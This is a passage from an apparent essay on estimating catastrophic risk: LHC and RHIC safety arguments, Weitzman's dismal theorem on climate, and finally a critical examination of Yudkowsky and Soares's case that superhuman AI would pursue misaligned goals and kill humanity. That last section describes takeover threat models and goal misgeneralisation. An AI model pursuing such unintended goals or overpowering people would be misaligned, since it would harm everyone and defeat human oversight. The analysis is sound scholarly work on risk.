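Analysts usually call this problem "model uncertainty", the chance that the model behind an estimate is wrong. Ord and colleagues prefer to distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In the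 nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

Ord and colleagues argue that if a report puts a risk at one in a billion and its argument is wrong, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because practically every other possible value is above one in a billion.

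### Where the risk given a flaw comes from

The weak point is *P*(*X* | not *A*), which the formula requires but doesn't supply. A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion, as when a student makes a mistake in proving that there is no largest prime number. When a safety argument fails, we are left with whatever reason we had to expect a disaster before we heard the argument.

That reason may be very slight. If we keep the one in a thousand chance of a flaw but put the risk given a flaw at one in a million, the total is about two in a billion, only double the figure in the report. If the risk given a flaw is one in a trillion, the total is slightly lower than the report's figure. So doubt doesn't always raise a tiny estimate.

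Ord and colleagues recognise that this term is the hardest to estimate. To show what the LHC's defenders would need, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say we have very little idea what this risk is, and that putting it below 0.15% without a substantive argument would be too bold.

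But if we have very little idea, it is just as bold to put the probability above 0.15%. Their view is about who should have to produce the argument, and it is reasonable to expect one from people who want to run an experiment with the whole planet at stake. That doesn't mean the risk is high. A critic who tells the public that the LHC has a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth needs evidence for that number, just as CERN does for its own.

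Physicists can say something about the missing term. Giddings and Mangano explain that their evidence from dense stars would be needed only if several unlikely things were all true. Gravity would have to become strong at the LHC's energies. Hawking's theory and more general reasons for expecting black holes to decay would both have to be wrong. The black holes would also have to lose their electric charge, although the process that would remove it relies on principles much like those behind Hawking's theory.

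Suppose someone puts the first of these at 1%, the second at one in 10,000, and the third, given the other two, at 1%. The chance of all three is then one in a hundred million. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that the argument from dense stars is flawed, the risk is at most one in a trillion, or less than 0.01 expected deaths. These figures are guesses, and the calculation could itself be flawed, but it shows how much the estimate depends on what one believed about black holes at the start.

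Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so Ord and colleagues' argument might seem to forbid dropping one. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so the world seems just as likely to end if we *don't* drop the pencil, and the two risks cancel out. The reply is good, but it means that the possibility of error can't justify caution by itself, which they come close to conceding. A collider differs from a pencil because physicists had already described mechanisms by which it might do harm, in theories they had developed for other purposes.

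### Adding a second argument

Ord and colleagues show that producing more safety arguments is useful even though any of them may be flawed. Suppose two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of disaster is still one in a thousand when both fail, the second term of the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

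"Probing the Improbable" praises Giddings and Mangano for building a safety case that doesn't depend on a single assumption. If black holes don't evaporate, they should at least keep their charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is then evidence that they are harmless. If they can lose their charge too, the survival of dense stars is still evidence that they are harmless.

This calculation depends heavily on the two arguments being independent. Suppose both fail if a shared assumption is wrong, and that assumption has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that both fail is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before, and adding a third argument that depends on the same assumption can't bring it below one in 10,000. If two good arguments from established physics are both wrong, the world is stranger than we thought, so the risk of disaster may also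 be higher than when only one fails.

The safety arguments at CERN shared an author as well as some of their physics. Mangano co-wrote both the black hole study and the official safety review, which relied on the study for its treatment of neutral black holes. Someone checking his own work may miss the same mistake twice, though the overlap isn't evidence that there was one. Ord and colleagues suggest appointing one team to assess the risk and another to try to show that the experiment is dangerous. Other physicists have since done some of the checking. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) analysed a proposed machine about seven times as powerful as the LHC, and included ways of producing black holes in space that nobody had considered.

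### Kent's criticism of the Brookhaven assessments

The physicist Adrian Kent had found problems with collider safety arguments well before the LHC opened. In 1999 Brookhaven asked four physicists to report on the dangers of RHIC. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that they said theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster and empirical evidence also ruled it out. A group at CERN, led by Alvaro de Rújula, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of a rapid disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below two in a hundred million.

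Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He thought the American government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. By the same calculation, the Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, gives 60,000 expected deaths. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply in this way, but people who assess other dangers do it routinely.

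Kent says that these figures are upper limits. The evidence from the sky was consistent with no risk at all, which he thought current theory implied. He meant that this evidence could not, without theory, exclude a risk as bad as 120 deaths, not that he was predicting those deaths. The panels could not add theory as a second, independent argument, because they had already used it to interpret the evidence.

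He also found a plain error in how the Brookhaven panel had described its results. In the first version of their report, the physicists wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how they had made this error. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be *e*^(−10,000), effectively zero. If the chance of a disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, we should expect only one dangerous strangelet, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be *e*^(−1), or about 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance of one.

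The panel withdrew the remark after Kent complained. But as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reapprove the experiment based on the corrected report.

Kent based his own standard on British rules for nuclear waste, under which the highest acceptable risk was a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. For a risk of killing the whole human population, this gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about 10⁻²² if we also count future generations.

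The symmetry charge becomes serious again at odds this small. Kent grants that the experiments might lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this is not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. They might also lead to a harmful discovery. Nobody can compare possibilities so remote, so we can't use a risk of that size to decide whether running the machine or leaving it off is more dangerous. Kent's criticism is much stronger against a limit of one in 100,000, where the known mechanism matters more than anything we might imagine in favor of running the machine.

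### What survival can show

The Earth's long survival is weak evidence that colliders are safe, because observers can exist only where life has survived. It was weak evidence for Taleb's trust in nature for the same reason. Tegmark and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). Even if disasters sterilised most regions of the universe every 10,000 years, any observers would find that their own planet had survived for billions of years. The safety case for RHIC did not account for this effect, and the collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the omission.

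The remedy is to look at things that could have been destroyed without killing us. The other planets are still there, and so are stars more than ten billion years old. The white dwarfs in the LHC safety case are also good evidence, because astronomers would have survived to notice if the old ones were missing.

This remedy doesn't work for a bubble of lower-energy space. The bubble would expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy a distant star before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used when the Earth formed, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such natural disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Assuming that accelerators are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, they put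 the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

Kent found a mistake here too. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he replied that if disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to last long enough to produce observers as one that forms early. The date is evidence only about disasters that would also have stopped the planet from forming. A bubble of lower-energy space would have done that, but a black hole or strangelet that arrived before the planet formed probably wouldn't have. In a revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date only for the bubble. Kent also rejected the factor of a thousand, because on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions it was only ten.

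So experts had missed mistakes in the safety case for RHIC, and then in the attempt to repair it. This supports Ord and colleagues' view that flaws are common. But each time physicists corrected or replaced an argument, the new one still indicated safety, which is some reason to think the risk is low even when an argument is flawed.

The LHC has been colliding protons at high energy, with long breaks, since 2010. It seems more reasonable to count this record as evidence of safety than to dismiss it, because people were alive before the LHC started and could say then how likely they thought they were to survive. Some people would dismiss it because nobody would be here to report a disaster. Others would compare it to surviving a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he can still infer that the marksmen probably meant to miss.

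It makes little practical difference which view is right, because a short record without disaster, like that of modified crops, is evidence only against very large risks. If the LHC had a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth each year, our chance of surviving ten years would have been 99.999%, almost the same as with no risk.

The record is even weaker evidence about slow disasters. By Giddings and Mangano's figures, if space-time had six dimensions, a stable black hole might take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. One made in 2010 would still be far too small for anyone to notice. The reason not to worry is the evidence from white dwarfs, which was available before the machine started.

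Physicists have learned more from the LHC's detectors than from its safety record. Ellis and colleagues argued that heavy nuclei collide at such high temperatures that a strangelet is about as likely to form as an ice cube in a furnace. They said that the LHC's first thousand heavy-nucleus collisions would be enough for an initial test of the theory behind this claim. Physicists have also searched the LHC's data for signs of extra dimensions and microscopic black holes, and have found none. They would probably have survived such a discovery, and it would have given them a reason to stop and re-examine the safety case.

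## Martin Weitzman's theorem on catastrophic climate change

Physicists could put a limit on the danger from colliders by studying old stars that had survived similar collisions. Climate scientists have no comparable evidence, because nobody has watched a planet like ours while its carbon dioxide rose this fast. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (1942–2019) argued that this lack of experience was a reason for caution.

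Weitzman (2009) proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss is infinite when we have only limited evidence about how bad the future might be. He called this the dismal theorem. It seems to give a mathematical basis for Jonas's claim that weak foresight and enormous stakes together justify caution.

### How much a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the planet

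Climate sensitivity is the average warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. It said it couldn't rule out much higher values.

Weitzman wanted to know how likely high values of climate sensitivity were. The IPCC had listed 22 studies, each with its own probability distribution. From each study he took the warming that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. One study set no upper limit, so he used 8.2°C for it, from elsewhere in the IPCC's report. The average of these figures was 7°C. He concluded that the chance of more than 7°C was roughly 5%, and the chance of more than 10°C roughly 1%.

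He then allowed for the carbon dioxide and methane that warming might release from thawing ground. Without any feedback, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. If each degree of warming causes a further *g* degrees, and those cause more in turn, the total is

1.2 / (1 − *g*).

When *g* is 0.6, the total is 3°C. Margaret Torn and John Harte had estimated from Antarctic ice cores that the extra gases would add about 0.067 to *g*. That raises 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to about 11.5°C and 10°C to more than 22°C, because *g* is close to 1 in those two cases. Weitzman rounded these results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, within very roughly two centuries.

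Weitzman called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The theorem doesn't depend on them, but he used them to argue that extreme warming was likely enough to worry about. In a later article he cited a study of how much heat and humidity the human body can stand. If the world warmed by 11°C or 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat could kill a person in about six hours.

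### From limited evidence to an infinite loss

Let *C* be future consumption, meaning what people have to live on after climate damage, with today's level set at 1. Economists often assume that the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve. If they know how wide the curve is, they can calculate the chance of a collapse of any size, and the chance of a terrible one is tiny.

But they have to estimate the width from limited evidence, which always leaves some chance that the true curve is much wider. Suppose we are 99% sure that the standard deviation, the usual measure of width, is 1, and think there is a 1% chance that it is 3. If it is 1, an outcome at least 6 units below average has a chance of about one in a billion. If it is 3, the chance is about 2.3%. Averaging the two gives about 0.023%, or one in 4,400, and almost all of it comes from the possibility we thought unlikely. (Ord and colleagues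 did the same kind of sum for safety arguments that might be flawed.)

Weitzman allows for every possible width, however large, and assumes that the probabilities of the larger ones decline only gradually. Averaging over all of them produces a fat tail. If *x* is the size of the fall in the logarithm of consumption, the probability of a very large fall is then roughly proportional to

*x*^(−*m*),

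where *m* grows with the number of observations and with what we knew beforehand.

The other half of the argument is about how much consumption matters to people who have little of it. The value of one extra unit of consumption is called marginal utility, and economists often take it to be *C*^(−*η*), where *η* measures how strongly people dislike risk. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who consume 1% of what we do. In terms of *x*, marginal utility is then *e*^(2*x*).

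To find the expected marginal utility, we multiply each value by its probability and add up the results. In the tail, we are adding up terms proportional to

*e*^(2*x*) × *x*^(−*m*).

Suppose *m* is 10. The product is about 0.05 when *x* is 10, about 23,000 when *x* is 20, and about 190 billion when *x* is 30. Because the product keeps growing, the sum has no finite value. More evidence makes *m* larger, which delays this growth but doesn't prevent it. With a bell curve of known width, the probabilities fall fast enough to keep the sum finite.

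Taken literally, the result means that society should give up nearly everything it has now to secure a little more consumption for the future. But the infinity comes entirely from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive. When *x* is 10, consumption is less than one twenty-thousandth of today's, and everyone would have starved long before it fell that far.

Weitzman knew this, so he put a floor under consumption. He based its level on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, by analogy with what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Let *V* be that value as a multiple of current consumption, and *q* the chance of a catastrophe that ends everything. If *η* is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger works out as

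*Vq* / (1 + *Vq*).

Weitzman puts *V* at around 100 for a single human life and thinks it should be much higher for civilisation. With a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, society should pay 33% of its consumption if *V* is 100, 83% if *V* is 1,000, and 98% if *V* is 10,000. So the floor makes the amount finite, but the amount depends on *V*, which nobody knows how to measure.

The share also depends on *q*. If *V* is 1,000 and the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the share falls to 0.1%. High stakes multiply the probability we put in but don't determine what it should be.

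### Two advisers on fire insurance

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) answered his critics with the fire-insurance example that Rendall later adapted. If two advisers you find equally credible disagree about whether you need cover, you should not decide by tossing a coin.

Weitzman gave no figures. In Rendall's version, a fire would cost you $500,000, the policy costs $200, and the advisers put the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If you trust them equally, the chance is

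0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00055,

and your expected loss is $275. You should buy the policy, although the first adviser's figure alone would make it worth only $50.

Weitzman draws the same conclusion about climate policy. Someone who thinks he and a less worried economist are equally likely to be right should lean towards Weitzman's advice, because wrongly ignoring it would be much worse than wrongly following it.

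This reasoning is sound if you trust both advisers equally. But suppose a third adviser says your house is certain to burn down this year. If you give him even 1% of your trust, his claim alone adds $5,000 to the expected loss. Someone who can raise the figure just by making a more alarming claim should have to justify it. Fire insurance is also an easy case because buying it doesn't cause fires, so we needn't compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing.

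### Where the critics locate the infinity

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the theorem's infinite result to its formula for marginal utility. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, agrees that an extra unit of consumption would be worth a great deal to people close to starvation, but argues that its value would still be finite. If we put any upper limit on marginal utility, its expected value is finite too, even with a fat tail.

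Weitzman compares two sets of probabilities for warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C, but one has a thin tail and the other a fat one. He assumes damage severe enough that 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption. He also lets marginal utility rise with temperature up to some limit. The table shows the expected marginal utility in his model when *η* is 2, with today's value set at 1.

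| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 8°C, the case for cutting emissions is stronger under the thin-tailed probabilities, because moderate warming is more likely under them. The chance of at least 2°C of warming is 36%, compared with 23% under the fat-tailed ones. So greater uncertainty about extremes doesn't always strengthen the case for caution.

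Weitzman replied that infinity was "a side show". His main objection was that the results of cost-benefit analysis depend on details nobody can justify. The table supports this, since the fat-tailed figure nearly doubles when the limit moves from 8°C to 20°C, and nobody knows where the limit should be. In his own example, avoiding a 1 in 20 chance of the death of humanity would be worth about ten years' income per person, if each life is given the usual value for an American life. He admitted that the example was easy to criticise.

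But this reply removes much of the theorem's force. If the result depends on an arbitrary limit, we should distrust calculations used to justify enormous sacrifices as well as those used to justify small ones. Weitzman concluded that economists should be more modest. He still thought fat tails were a reason for stronger policies, though he conceded it was unclear how much stronger.

William Nordhaus of Yale, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations don't meet. In a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he pointed out that under Weitzman's formula for utility, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of it hitting us, even 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies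 accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Antony Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) also concerns how economists measure welfare. In the usual formula, a catastrophe is a world in which everyone is alive but extremely poor. If billions of people die instead, we need to know how bad it is for people to die or never to be born, and we can't learn that from a curve relating utility to consumption.

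Nordhaus also objected to the starting assumptions, which statisticians call the prior. Weitzman's calculation assumes that scientists start out knowing almost nothing about the spread of outcomes and can learn about it only from observations. But scientists already know enough physics to judge some values far more plausible than others. Weitzman granted that a prior that ruled out large spreads firmly enough would make the answer finite, but he replied that the answer would then depend heavily on that prior.

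Nordhaus had a stronger argument about the 22 studies. By averaging their separate upper limits, Weitzman had exaggerated their combined uncertainty. Suppose one researcher measures something 10 times and another measures it 10,000 times. The average of their margins of error is about half the first researcher's margin, but if they pool their data, the margin is about the same as the second researcher's.

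Nordhaus tried to set an upper limit on climate sensitivity using 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records. Carbon dioxide and temperature rose and fell together, partly because carbon dioxide warms the planet and partly because a warmer planet releases carbon dioxide. Attributing the whole relationship to carbon dioxide's warming effect should therefore overestimate the sensitivity. Nordhaus's estimate on this basis was about 11°C, and he suggested ignoring values above about 12°C. He argued that the theorem no longer applies if temperature has a firm limit.

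Weitzman had anticipated this, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage very high temperatures would do, so the possible loss is still practically unlimited. He thought Nordhaus's own model showed the problem. In that model, 10°C of warming costs 19% of world output. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, people would end up 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had designed his damage formula for small temperature changes and never meant it for such large ones. In a later paper, *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, he asked how far such formulas might mislead economists.

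The charge of selectivity therefore applies to both sides. An economist who rejects a 1% chance of 20°C of warming as speculation can't treat a 19% loss at 10°C as established.

Nordhaus looked for evidence about extreme losses in the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls in output of more than 50% were surprisingly common, and wars and commodity prices were among the main causes. But the tail he found was not fat enough for the theorem, because expected marginal utility would be infinite only if *η* were above about 4, which is higher than economists usually observe. This evidence is useful for national disasters but much weaker for a global one, because a country that collapses can usually get food, loans and refuge from others that haven't.

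### Whether people can wait and learn

The theorem compares only two dates, the present and a distant future, so it leaves out what people might learn and do in between. According to Rendall, Nordhaus argued that a catastrophe would require climate sensitivity and damage to be improbably high, and scientists and governments to stay improbably complacent as the warning signs appeared.

Weitzman replied that waiting for evidence of harm is unsafe because carbon dioxide stays in the air too long. A city can wait before cleaning up soot, because soot soon settles. But if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and people then stopped all emissions forever, the concentration would still be about 650 parts per million after a hundred years and about 500 after a thousand. The level before the Industrial Revolution was 280.

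This is a strong argument against relying on emergency emission cuts. People could still adapt, remove carbon dioxide from the air or reflect some sunlight back into space. Weitzman wanted much more research on cooling the planet artificially, though he warned that such cooling might have nasty side effects. He also granted that some spending on clean energy might prove unnecessary, and that the money couldn't be recovered.

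Estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed since 2009. In its 2021 report, the IPCC kept its best estimate of 3°C but narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. It did so by combining evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming so far, and ancient climates. It thought it very likely that the true value was between 2°C and 5°C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman had given a 5% chance to values above 7°C. His own adjustment for gases from thawing ground would raise 5°C to about 7°C, well short of the 11.5°C he calculated.

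The improvement supports Nordhaus's view that scientists can learn about extremes without waiting for one to happen. But the IPCC was less confident about the upper end of its range than about the lower end, and newer work has not made high values look less likely. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that climate models with low sensitivity, especially below 2.5°C, failed to reproduce the trend in the Earth's energy balance that satellites had measured since 2001. The same year, the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, above the IPCC's likely range. And no one knows from experience how an economy would cope with 6°C of warming.

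### Why higher emissions are the more dangerous choice

Nordhaus also objected that the theorem contains no policies, a criticism that matters more for policy than the dispute over infinity. The theorem concerns how much we should worry about the future, not whether cutting emissions would make that future safer. If an asteroid were coming and nobody could deflect it, the expected loss might be enormous, but we would have no reason to spend money on rockets.

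Carbon dioxide doesn't appear in the theorem. The economist John Geweke had already found the same kind of infinity in 2001, in models of ordinary economic growth. It comes from our uncertainty about the spread of future consumption, and that uncertainty would remain if we stopped burning coal tomorrow. On Weitzman's assumptions, then, the expected loss could be infinite whether or not we cut emissions. Godard found the same problem in Jonas's rule. To choose between cutting emissions and not cutting them, we need a reason to think that one is more dangerous.

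Physics supplies the reason. John Tyndall showed in his laboratory around 1860 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and satellites now measure the effect from space. The eventual warming at a concentration of *G* parts per million is roughly

*S* × log₂(*G* / 280),

where *S* is the climate sensitivity. Suppose *S* is only 2°C. Then a concentration of 450 leads to about 1.4°C of warming and a concentration of 700 to about 2.6°C. If *S* is 5°C, the figures are 3.4°C and 6.6°C. We don't know whether staying at the lower level would prevent 1.2°C of warming or 3.2°C, but we do know that it would prevent some. This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed.

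Weitzman calculated how the chance of extreme warming depends on the concentration of greenhouse gases, measured as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. He used both a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed probability distribution.

| Concentration (parts per million) | At least 5°C, fat tail | At least 5°C, thin tail | At least 10°C, fat tail | At least 10°C, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.83% | Below 0.001% |
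| 700 | 25% | 29% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 900 | 52% | 51% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

These percentages are probably too high, because he based them on older, wider estimates of climate sensitivity. But in every column the danger grows with the concentration, so people who disagree about the shape of the tail can still agree about which choice is riskier.

The comparison could fail if cutting emissions caused some other catastrophe. In Manson's story, the cuts cause a depression that leads to nuclear war, but nobody has evidence for this comparable to the evidence that carbon dioxide traps heat. Rendall therefore does not count our ignorance about the climate as symmetric.

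Weitzman also had to rely on knowledge of mechanisms when critics asked why his theorem didn't justify alarm about everything. Nordhaus warned, in a passage that Rendall quotes, that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman answered by comparing climate change with other threats. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and the chance over two centuries is tiny. He was not very worried about modified crops either, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature over millions of years, and few of those that survive in a farmer's field would do well in the wild. Taleb and his colleagues appealed to the same evolutionary history to argue that modified crops threaten ruin, a disagreement about biology that a theorem about tails can't resolve.

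Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed much less about the climate. Nordhaus has long supported a carbon tax, and in his draft he wrote that the older economic analyses recommended modest cuts at first and much tighter limits later. Weitzman complained that such plans typically let carbon dioxide approach 700 parts per million, although ice cores show it had not passed 300 in the 800,000 years before the industrial age. Both men thought higher emissions were more dangerous, but they disagreed about how much people should pay to avoid the danger. That depends on the cost of clean energy, how we value future lives, and the damage at temperatures no civilisation has experienced.

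## The prediction that superhuman AI would kill everyone

Weitzman and his critics disagreed about how bad climate change might be, but they could all point to measurements showing that higher emissions were more dangerous. People who fear an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human have no such measurements, because nobody has built one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, are nevertheless far more certain than Weitzman was. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that every person on Earth will die if anybody builds such a machine with anything like today's methods.

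Most people who warn of catastrophe can answer the charge that they contradict themselves by pointing out that they only said it may happen. Yudkowsky and Soares can't give that answer, because they say superhuman AI would kill everyone. They also hold that nobody can foresee what the AI would want or how it would get it. So they have to explain how anyone can know the outcome without knowing the events that lead to it.

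### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers start with billions of adjustable numbers and run a procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers so that the system does better on a set of examples. The system's behaviour comes from this training, not from instructions that engineers write line by line. Training produces systems that work, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but nobody can read the finished numbers and work out what a system will do in a new situation.

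They use "superintelligence" for a system that would exceed every human at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises their argument for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Its main steps are:

1. Companies are trying to build a superintelligence, and no law of physics stands in their way, so somebody will eventually succeed unless governments stop them.
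2. A system that engineers train to succeed at difficult tasks will pursue goals, in the plain sense in which a chess program pursues a win.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones the engineers had in mind.
4. It could achieve almost any of those goals better without people than with them.
5. If it came into conflict with humanity, it would win.
6. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, because everyone would be dead.

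A superhuman AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it would pursue something that seems pointless to us, and that our extinction "would be a side effect".

This is a conditional prediction, the kind that Popper allowed, and the people making it hope to prevent the condition through an international treaty that stops the research. Deutsch would still call the forecast prophecy unless a good explanation lay behind it, so a lot depends on whether steps 3 to 5 provide one.

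### Easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares begin *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by separating easy calls about the future from hard ones, and the first page of their supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, uses this distinction as its heading. Predicting when something will happen or who will do it is usually a hard call. According to a passage quoted in *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one kind of easy call starts from noticing that the laws of physics allow something.

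Quirk quotes two other examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. We can't predict which lottery numbers you will choose or which will come up, but we can predict that you won't win. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, we can't predict where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but we can predict that the ice will have melted.

We can safely predict that you will lose the lottery and that the ice will melt because we know, in each case, that most of the possible outcomes are of one kind and that the process doesn't favour the others. Our ignorance doesn't make either prediction safe. If players choose six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million combinations, and we know that the machine drawing the balls favours none of them. If we learned that your brother had rigged the machine, there would still be 14 million combinations, but we could no longer be sure that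 you would lose. Similarly, nearly every possible arrangement of the molecules is liquid, and physicists know that nothing in the water steers the molecules towards the few arrangements that aren't.

### What a chess player has to know

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the example of chess than on lotteries. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* considers a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. You can easily predict that Stockfish will win, even though you would have to be as good as it is to predict its moves.

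Chess ratings show how little this prediction requires. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, her expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99%. We can use the formula without knowing any of the moves, but we need the players' ratings, which are based on the results of earlier games. No superintelligence has ever competed with humanity, so we would have to judge its advantage by more general arguments.

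We also need to know what the player wants. Yudkowsky made this point himself in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He wrote that he could predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would beat a lesser grandmaster "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, as long as the friend drives competently and wants him to catch his flight.

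The prediction changes if the goal does. When a grandmaster plays her six-year-old son and wants him to enjoy the game, we can be fairly sure she will lose. If a driver is a kidnapper, his skill and his knowledge of the city make it less likely that his passenger will catch his flight.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim otherwise. They say that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. An optimist could therefore use the chess analogy to forecast paradise, if he had reason to think the machine would want people to flourish. Also, one chess player can win only if the other loses, and no such rule applies to machines and people. So the analogy supports step 5, but steps 3 and 4 need separate arguments.

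### Painting the barn for the wrong reasons

The argument for step 3 appears on another page of the supplement, about why an AI might not pursue what its engineers trained it to pursue. If engineers train an AI to paint a barn red, they can reward only what it does, and many different motives would lead it to do the same thing. It might end up with a preference for bright colours, for moving its arm smoothly, or for approving looks from the owner. Nobody can tell these preferences apart while it is painting the barn. If it later becomes much cleverer and finds better ways to get bright colours, it may pursue those instead of painting barns.

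Yudkowsky and Soares think human evolution shows that this really happens. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, but few people want as many descendants as possible, and the opening of sperm banks did not cause a rush of eager donors. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares offered people a million children who would each carry one of their chromosomes, for a dollar. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. (They advise against taking the poll too seriously.)

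Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with natural selection. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the system directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel, because someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

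A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that engineers don't choose the numbers one by one either. They write a simple rule for scoring and updating the system, and genes could specify an equally simple rule for a brain. But another difference Kraus mentions seems harder to answer. Nobody supervised evolution, while engineers can stop the training, test the system and change what they are doing.

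The human example shows that a system can succeed in training without adopting the intended goal, but not how often this happens or how much the resulting goal differs from the intended one. Most people still want children and love the ones they have, which is much closer to what natural selection favored than a world without people is to what engineers want.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they write that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". These two claims are consistent, just as you can be unable to predict the winning lottery numbers and still know that your ticket will very probably lose. The comparison holds only if there are vastly more bad goals than good ones and training does not favour the good ones.

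### Counting the possible goals

Suppose we list every goal a machine might have and give each an equal chance. If people would survive under only a few of these goals, the machine will almost certainly have one that would kill everyone.

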